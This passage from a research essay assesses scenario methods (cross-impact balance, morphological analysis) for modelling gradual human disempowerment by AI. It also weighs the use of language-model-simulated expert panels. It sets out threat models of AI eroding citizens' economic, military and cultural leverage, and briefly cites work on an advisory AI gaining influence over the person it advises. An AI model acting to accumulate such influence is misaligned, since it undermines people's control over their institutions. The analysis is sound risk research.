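Of the 14 million possible combinations, Ross and colleagues list five that are consistent under the matrix. These scenarios look familiar, since they are in effect a bad future, a middling one and a good one. Two are locked into fossil fuels and differ only in the level of conflict over land. Two are intermediate and differ only in how fast officials grant permits. The fifth reaches net zero and differs from both fossil-fuel scenarios in all 15 drivers.

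The crowdsourced matrix had much the same pattern, so language models aren't the only possible cause. Still, one would expect this pattern from a model that has learned the usual story of the energy transition and applies "good things promote good things" in cell after cell. CIB would then reproduce the familiar story it was meant to avoid. The risk is at least as great for AI futures, because a model's training data probably includes the best-known storylines about AI. A matrix filled in by people for the same 15 drivers would help show how much of the pattern comes from the model.

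Simulated judgements can also be reused without a clear statement that they were simulated. Ross states that the data for his pathways came from AI-simulated panels. In the later paper, Ross and colleagues use the same matrix and refer to scores "agreed by the experts", but they don't mention in the text that a model played those experts. The only indication is the title in the reference list.

### Model panels against human panels

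Other researchers have compared simulated panels with human ones, but mostly on probabilities rather than cross-impact scores. In an early test, Mueller, Thoring and colleagues used ChatGPT as an extra expert in a Delphi study (*Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI*). According to Lorenz and Fritz's summary, ChatGPT's ratings correlated moderately with the human ratings and had a positive bias.

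Lorenz and Fritz ran more demanding tests with newer models. They had each model play a panel of five experts, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. In one test, the panels estimated how often an AI agent would succeed at security tasks, given the results of other agents. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the tasks, the estimates lost most of their accuracy, so the models were using the evidence and not just guessing typical numbers.

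On the malware question, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of the two human panels by 5.0 points on average, less than a third of the gap between the human panels. Claude Opus 4.1 differed from the same panel by 12.8 points. By that standard, replacing a human panel with a model changes the answer no more than replacing it with another human panel.

The same study has good evidence that simulated experts share errors. One question asked about the size of a ransomware payment, and gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. In both models' panels, four of the five experts misread the question and started from the two figures multiplied together, $165,000. The models came from different companies, yet a majority vote would have confirmed the mistake. Lorenz and Fritz found it by reading the models' reasoning, and corrected it by making the question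 clearer.

Giving a model different roles adds little variety. In the ransomware study, different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by only 0.5 after they had seen a summary of one another's answers. The same role on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and still by 4.4 afterwards. Ross and Ross mention that a different model could play each expert, and these figures suggest that this would be worthwhile.

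The models also understated their uncertainty. The ranges they gave as plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. If Gemini was similarly overconfident when it assigned confidence codes, the simulated scores varied too little and the scenarios look more robust than they are.

Questions about the distant future were the hardest. Lorenz and Fritz used two AI models to repeat a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. For 2050 under strong warming, the median estimate was about 65 millimetres from both models and 120 from the human experts. For 2300, the two models differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. The models agreed most with people on questions close to known figures and least on questions far from them, and most questions about AI and society are of the second kind. Newer models may do better, but nobody can yet check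 any model's answers about 2300.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes similar interest and doubt. Some participants worried that simulated experts are too new and lack validation. Many wanted to test them anyway, because few people know both AI development and the field at risk, and their time is expensive. The report calls calibration a key unsolved problem and notes that the human baseline is also uncertain, because human groups differ so much.

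### Comparing matrices

The Cascade Institute did compare cross-impact scores when it had Claude fill in its matrix of global crises, but a matrix can agree closely with another in most cells and still be useless. A matrix with zero in every cell would match the four-driver matrix exactly in 67% of cells and come within one point in 79%. But it would rule out none of the 16 scenarios, because every state would tie and all the scenarios would count as consistent.

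Comparing the scenarios that two matrices produce is more informative, and the Cascade Institute also did this. A good test would go further and have two human panels and several different models score the same drivers from the same briefing, without seeing one another's answers. If the models' scenarios differed from each human panel's by no more than the two panels' scenarios differed from each other, that would be a reasonable case for using models. The models could still share the errors of the people whose writing they were trained on.

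### A model argues and people decide

A language model can also play a smaller role. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, used morphological analysis to imagine Earth a thousand years from now, as a guide to what astronomers might look for on other planets. Claude supplied arguments about whether pairs of states were consistent, and the researchers decided.

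One of their two boxes describes society. The economy has scarcity or doesn't; one person, a few people, everyone or nobody rules; and society is hierarchical or distributed. That makes 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 scenarios and 20 pairs of values. One pair combines rule by nobody with a hierarchical society, and whether that is a contradiction depends largely on what the words mean. A model can help by suggesting an example that the researchers missed, which they can then judge for themselves. They have less evidence for judging how strongly one trend will affect another in thirty years.

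Of the study's ten final scenarios, four keep growing, three are stable without growth, two have collapsed into a stable state, and one alternates between growth and collapse. Only one has growth rapid enough that it could lead to interstellar expansion, although researchers in this field have often assumed such growth. So working with a model doesn't have to lead back to the familiar story. This result may be largely due to the box, which Haqq-Misra and colleagues designed to cover very general possibilities.

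This arrangement has its own risk, because people who read a fluent argument first may simply accept it. A team could guard against this by recording its own judgements before looking at the model's, then discussing only the pairs where the two differ.

### Where human time is best spent

Saving experts' time is a fairly weak argument for simulated panels. At the pace of the climate workshop, the 1,890 scores for Germany would take about 17.5 hours of expert time, which several people could share. A much clearer advantage of models is that the scoring can be repeated easily. A team can change a definition, add a driver or switch to another model and have a complete new matrix soon afterwards, whereas few experts would agree to score the same matrix twenty times.

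That suggests several different models could draft the matrix, and the team could use sensitivity testing to find the scores that, if changed, would alter which scenarios are consistent. Human experts would concentrate on those scores. In the four-driver example, they would look at how revenue from AI firms affects citizens' influence, and at how AI capability and citizens' influence affect income from work. They should also check the zeros, because a random test won't flag a link that every model left out.

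## How well do they suit structural AI risk?

Gradual disempowerment is a hard test for both methods because the hypothesis is mostly about how slow changes in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. It seems that no one has published a CIB study of it yet. A team attempting one would first have to turn the arguments for and against the hypothesis into drivers and links.

### From arguments to links

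In an appendix, Kulveit and colleagues describe how the economy, the state and culture each affect the other two, which makes six links. Companies shape culture by advertising and owning media, and most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI. Companies also lobby governments, which write the rules of the market and influence what schools teach and what people may publish. Culture affects how people vote and which jobs they will take, so a new stigma can leave an industry short of talent.

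All six links can go into a CIB matrix as scores. They are of little use in morphological analysis because, as in the four-driver box, hardly any of them prevent two situations from coexisting. A box built from these links would keep most of its scenarios, including nearly all the disputed ones.

CIB can also represent a policy that reduces one harm but worsens another. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI before reliance on AI revenue removes their incentive to look after citizens. The money could support people who lose their jobs, but the tax would also make governments more reliant on AI revenue, so a CIB team would have to score both effects.

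Competition is harder to represent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and countries that resist AI will lose out to those that adopt it. A scenario has one state per driver for the whole society, so it can't show firms that resist AI shrinking while those that adopt it grow. A team can include competition as a pressure to adopt AI, but that assumes the outcome of the competition.

### Would anyone keep power?

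*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that everyone would lose power. Some people would still own the capital, so income would flow to them unless AI systems came to own property. Their spending would still shape culture, even if AI produced all of it. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and could probably coordinate to prevent it.

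The author therefore expects power to concentrate in a few hands. If developers solve the technical problem of aligning AI, the author guesses that everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a post by one of the disempowerment paper's authors, had already answered some objections of this kind. Critics say that the state will redistribute income, that culture and democratic institutions will restrain the state, and that economics or governance will protect culture. Each claim is reasonable alone, but all three systems weaken for the same reason, which is that they need people less. The post also questions whether people will have AI advisers that represent them. Powerful companies or governments will probably build the most capable systems, and weaker AI will have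 changed those institutions by then.

Ownership may not be much protection either. In a podcast interview, David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, points out that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison is a good warning to today's owners, but it is weaker evidence that humanity as a whole would lose out, because the wealth the aristocrats missed went to other people.

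In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People threatened by new technology have often fought back, from the Luddites who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the screenwriters who bargained for limits on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects Europe, the United States and China to diverge because their institutions differ. The criticism is a little too strong, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and revolution, though they argue that AI-run security forces could predict and suppress both.

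Jedlička suggests comparative scenario methods as a next step but doesn't offer a procedure for building scenarios. CIB would suit that purpose fairly well. A team can enter resistance as a hindering score as easily as it enters a reinforcing score, and then see which outweighs the other.

### A ten-driver design

The design below covers the main claims on both sides. It describes one country. Its states are short labels that a real team would have to define properly.

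| Driver | States |
|---|---|
| AI capability | assists with most jobs; does most office work; does nearly all work better and more cheaply |
| Work | wages are over half of national income; between a fifth and a half; under a fifth |
| Ownership | many people control AI-run capital; a few people do; in practice nobody does |
| State revenue | mainly people's earnings; mixed; mainly AI firms |
| Political influence of citizens | strong; partial; weak |
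| Cultural production | mostly by people; mixed; mostly by AI |
| Reliance on AI advice | officials and voters seldom use it; they use it but check it; they follow it by default |
| Military dependence on people | forces need mass cooperation; need people in some roles; need almost nobody |
| Competition between states | mild; strong; arms race |
| Regulation | people must make important decisions; limits in a few areas; few limits |

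A box of this size, like the one counted in the first section, has 59,049 scenarios and requires either 405 pair judgements or 810 CIB scores. At 30 seconds each, the CIB scores would take just under seven hours.

The ownership driver separates two futures that are easy to confuse. Citizens have weak influence in both. In the first, power has concentrated in the few people who control AI-run capital. In the second, nobody controls that capital in practice, so people in general have lost power. Someone who wants to prevent the first might break up AI companies, but that would do little about the second and could intensify the competition that drives it.

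### Defining two of the drivers

It is hard to decide which state of political influence a country is in without a definition that specifies a place, a date and a test. For one country in 2045, a team could ask whether citizens can remove the government in an election, and whether, over the previous ten years, policy has usually followed the majority when the majority disagreed with the largest AI firms. Influence is strong if both answers are yes, partial if only one is, and weak if neither is.

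"Partial" then covers both a country where elections change the government but not its policies and a country where an unelected government follows public opinion. The two would probably have different effects on regulation and on the army, but they would get the same scores in the matrix.

The test also fails if AI advice shapes what people want. The majority might then rarely disagree with the firms, which would leave few cases to count, and the test might not distinguish a contented country from a manipulated one.

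Other attempts have similar problems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human agency from 0 for none to 1 for strong, but does not specify how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority and no explicit goals, so it defines control at that scale as the collective ability to set and reset goals. This definition seems right as a description, but it is hard to see how an expert would score that ability.

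A team could replace the single driver with questions about particular decisions, such as whether voters can change who pays tax, whether soldiers can refuse an order, and whether a court can switch off an AI system that a ministry relies on. Experts can answer these more reliably, but each question becomes another driver.

Cultural production is easier to measure but further from the real issue. A team could define it as the share of adults' reading, watching and listening time that goes to works in which a person made the main creative choices. The three states would be over two thirds, one third to two thirds, and under one third. Kulveit and colleagues propose a similar measure.

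Someone would still have to decide how to classify an article that a person requested, AI drafted and the person edited. Hours also measure importance poorly, since background music would count for more than a speech that decided an election. And human art can thrive while the people who make it lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant than ever but who remain marginal within modern states.

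The critic on the Alignment Forum would raise the more basic objection that demand matters more than supply. If people choose freely among works that AI produced, they still steer the culture, even though the driver is in its lowest state. A better driver might be who decides what spreads: people, AI systems that choose for people, or AI systems that mostly produce for one another. That driver is much closer to the hypothesis, but nobody has a good way to measure it. Keeping both cultural drivers would raise the total from 810 judgements to 990.

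### Mixed futures in one frame

Despite these problems, a common list of drivers is useful for this subject because it makes specialists state their assumptions about systems outside their field. Economists have models of wages and political scientists have theories of the state, but the shell-games post argues that specialists often assume the other systems will keep working. With a common list, an economist who expects the state to redistribute income would have to help score how that would affect the state. Even if the economist judged that it would do no harm, the assumption would be written down for a political scientist to challenge.

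The design also includes futures that a single causal story leaves out. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) shows gradual disempowerment as a flowchart in which capable AI spreads, displaces workers and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. But people could instead live comfortably on state payments and have no say in anything important. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and suggest that prosperity might hide it. In another mixed future, wages almost disappear but the army still depends on people, so the government can't ignore them.

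Morphological analysis is enough to list such futures. CIB can help a team work out what would keep them going.

### Which links matter most?

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends mapping the interactions between people, institutions and AI systems to find places where a small intervention has a large effect, rather than trying to predict everything. CIB can turn this search into a calculation, as a small example shows.

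Suppose citizens' influence rests on three supports: the state needs their taxes, it needs them in the army and police, and they produce most of the culture. Each support adds 1 to the score for strong influence while it lasts and subtracts 1 once AI has replaced people in that role. Highly capable AI pushes each support towards replacement with a strength of 2. Strong citizen influence reduces that push by 1, and weak influence increases it by 1. As before, the numbers are invented.

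Without any protection, AI replaces people in all three areas and citizens become weak. If a law protects one support with a strength of 2, that support scores −2 + 1 + 2 = +1 while citizens are influential, so it holds. But the other two supports are lost, so strong influence scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and citizens become weak. The protected support then scores −2 − 1 + 2 = −1 and is lost too. If laws protect two supports, strong influence scores 1 + 1 − 1 = +1, and citizens can keep it.

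| Supports that laws protect | Strong influence consistent? | Weak influence consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | yes |
| One | no | yes |
| Two | yes | yes |
| Three | yes | yes |

This is a numerical version of the shell-games argument. Each specialist can point to another support, but one support is not enough here, and capable AI weakens all three at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* similarly argues that humanity's resilience has depended on having many parts that fail for different reasons.

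Even with all three laws, a scenario in which citizens have weak influence remains consistent. The laws would help a country whose citizens still have influence, but would not restore influence they had already lost.

A team that tested one protection at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them matters. The ten-driver design has 90 links between drivers, so testing each alone takes 90 runs, and testing every pair takes another 4,005. A computer can do that easily, but it is harder to decide what a protection would look like in practice and whether a government could maintain it.

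The same approach can help with claims about where disempowerment starts. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. In the small example, any two supports are enough, so culture has no special role. Culture would have to count for at least twice as much as each of the other supports before protecting it alone could be enough. People who disagree about culture's role could debate that ratio.

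### Missing drivers and hidden drift

The ten-driver design already omits several factors that are important in this literature. It has no driver for whether AI does what its owners want, which the Alignment Forum critic's argument depends on, or for organised resistance, which Jedlička emphasises. It also has none for whether people keep the skills to govern without AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that delegating decisions erodes those skills until people can no longer contest what AI decides, which makes the loss irreversible.

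Defenders of the method can reply that a written list makes such gaps easy to find. Adding all three would bring the design to 13 drivers and 1,404 judgements, the same number as in the climate study, so the work is feasible. But adding drivers only fixes gaps that somebody has noticed. The British AI scenarios had no driver for several social effects and the Polycrisis Core Model had none for culture, though experienced teams produced both.

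Careful listing can't solve the earlier problem of drift within a state. In the design, the work driver stays in its top state as long as wages exceed half of national income. Wages are about 60% of American GDP, so if that share fell by half a percentage point a year, the driver would stay in that state for 20 years. Meanwhile, government revenue, the army and culture could all drift in the same direction.

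More states would help, but five for each driver would require 2,250 judgements and give almost ten million scenarios. It would be better to put the boundaries between states where effects change. For example, if a government starts to neglect workers when taxes on wages provide less than a third of its revenue, one boundary should be at a third. Nobody yet knows where such points are, and Kulveit and colleagues list finding them as a research priority. Until they are known, a team should track the underlying figures separately and treat the states as rough summaries.

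### Influences that depend on one another

As with the two rival countries, it could be wrong simply to add influences here. The effect of state revenue on citizens' influence may depend on a third factor, the strength of institutions. Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained a strong democracy, probably in part because its institutions were strong before it found oil. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) suggests handling such cases with hypergraphs, which are networks in which one link can join three or more factors.

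A CIB team can add helper drivers if it knows where they are needed. Each of the ten drivers could respond to 36 pairs of the others, making 360 combinations. Experts would only have to note the cells where their answer is "it depends", rather than score every combination.

The links themselves may also change as AI takes over more of the state's work. An expert who scores the effect of elections on policy from past experience is relying on a time when governments always needed people. Using that score for a world of highly capable AI assumes elections will work as well as before, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

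One answer is to score a separate matrix for each level of AI capability. The other nine drivers need 648 judgements per matrix, or 1,944 for all three levels. This would make experts state which links they expect to weaken, but they would still have no evidence about the most advanced level, since nobody has seen a society with AI that capable.

### People who react

A matrix treats a society's response as fixed, but people plan ahead and respond to one another. The Alignment Forum critic thinks a few national leaders and company heads would find ways to cooperate because they deal with each other repeatedly. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very advanced AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development before it arrives.

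Adding a driver for public expectations would capture some of this, but not bluffing, secret deals or a government that changes its mind after seeing what a rival does. For those, it makes more sense to run an exercise in which people play the different sides, starting from a few CIB scenarios, and see whether they can move events away from those scenarios.

Countries also respond to one another, but the design reduces the rest of the world to a single driver. Two countries with ten drivers each would have about 3.5 billion joint scenarios. A computer could still search these, but experts would have to judge how each country affects the other. Without a joint model like this, a team can't test the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that disempowerment would be global, or Jedlička's view that countries would go separate ways.

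### Stable, permanent and likely

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* usefully distinguishes losing influence from losing it permanently, which also requires that people have no realistic way to regain it. A consistent CIB scenario need not be permanent, because a determined political movement might still change it. It may also be unreachable, and the routes that succession suggests depend on the update rule.

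A scenario's consistency also doesn't show how likely it is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that scenarios without estimates of likelihood and harm can't support real decisions about trade-offs. That objection is strong if a government is deciding whether an expensive rule is worth its cost. It matters less if the government is deciding what to monitor, because a government can cheaply watch for several outcomes without ranking them. CIB also can't express a critic's guess that one outcome is ten times less likely than another, though it can help identify the links behind that guess.

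### Kilian's move towards measurement

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) combines scenarios with other tools. It focuses on how drivers affect one another, which the 14-driver study, also led by Kilian, barely considered. It divides structural risks into three groups: those that begin with existing social conditions, such as commercial pressure to release unsafe systems; those that begin with AI itself, such as algorithms that polarise voters; and feedback loops.

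One of its examples is the technological rivalry between the United States and China. China removed barriers between civilian and military research, which increased American distrust. American restrictions on advanced chips then encouraged a black market and sped up China's own chipmaking, which gave each side more reason to compete.

Kilian draws such relationships as a causal loop diagram, in which arrows show which factors increase or decrease others. A CIB matrix is a natural next step, because it gives each arrow a strength and lets a computer find the situations in which opposing pressures balance. Both loops in the example diagram reinforce risk, so a team would also need to look for loops that restrain it, as Jedlička recommends.

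The main forces in the paper are trust, power and incentives, each operating at levels from the individual to the world. These are helpful headings but would make poor CIB drivers. Splitting each force into three levels would give nine drivers and 648 judgements, and few experts could say how strongly "power" promotes "incentives". Narrower drivers, such as whether an army can function without human soldiers, are much easier to score.

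Kilian also proposes an index of structural risk that would combine data and expert ratings on how fast AI spreads, how far companies and armed forces integrate it, how well governments and companies manage it, and how dependent people and organisations become on it. An index like this could detect the drift that three-state drivers miss. But a single total could hide this drift, because new laws might offset growing dependence in the sum without reducing it. Publishing the four parts separately would avoid this.

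The index would then supply starting conditions for agent-based models, in which many simulated people, companies and governments follow rules and affect one another. Such a model can show cautious firms losing ground to bold ones, which CIB can't do. Kilian warns that too many agents and too much detail make a model useless, and suggests aiming for general principles. The paper sets out a research agenda but doesn't run the simulations, so it isn't yet clear how much they would add.

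### Choosing a method for each task

| Task | Suitable approach |
|---|---|
| Agree on terms and list futures that deserve attention | morphological analysis |
| Check whether a plan ignores mixed futures | morphological analysis |
| Find situations that could sustain themselves | CIB |
| Find the links that human influence depends on, or that two sides dispute | CIB |
| Estimate how fast influence could decline and whether voters could react in time | dynamic model |
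| See how cautious firms or countries fare against bold ones | agent-based model or exercise |
| Find out whether a decline has begun | data |
| Compare a policy's cost with the risk it removes | estimates of probability and harm |

A team could reasonably start with a morphological box to define its terms, since vague terms would undermine the later steps. It could then use CIB to find the few links that decide the outcome, and build dynamic models of only those links. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) is an example at about the right scale. It models how an AI system that only gives advice can gain influence over the person it advises, which relates to a small part of the ten-driver matrix.

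Data can help with some of the other links. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026) fits equations to figures on democracy, inequality and GDP per person for 148 countries and territories since the Cold War. The results broadly agree with other evidence that half-democratic governments are less durable than either democracies or autocracies, which gives some support to the idea that partial political influence tends not to last. However, all these governments depended on human work, so the data can't show whether democracies would remain durable without it.

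Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the role of AI in courts and security forces. Collecting them all would be expensive, but sensitivity tests on a CIB matrix could help a statistics office decide which to collect first.
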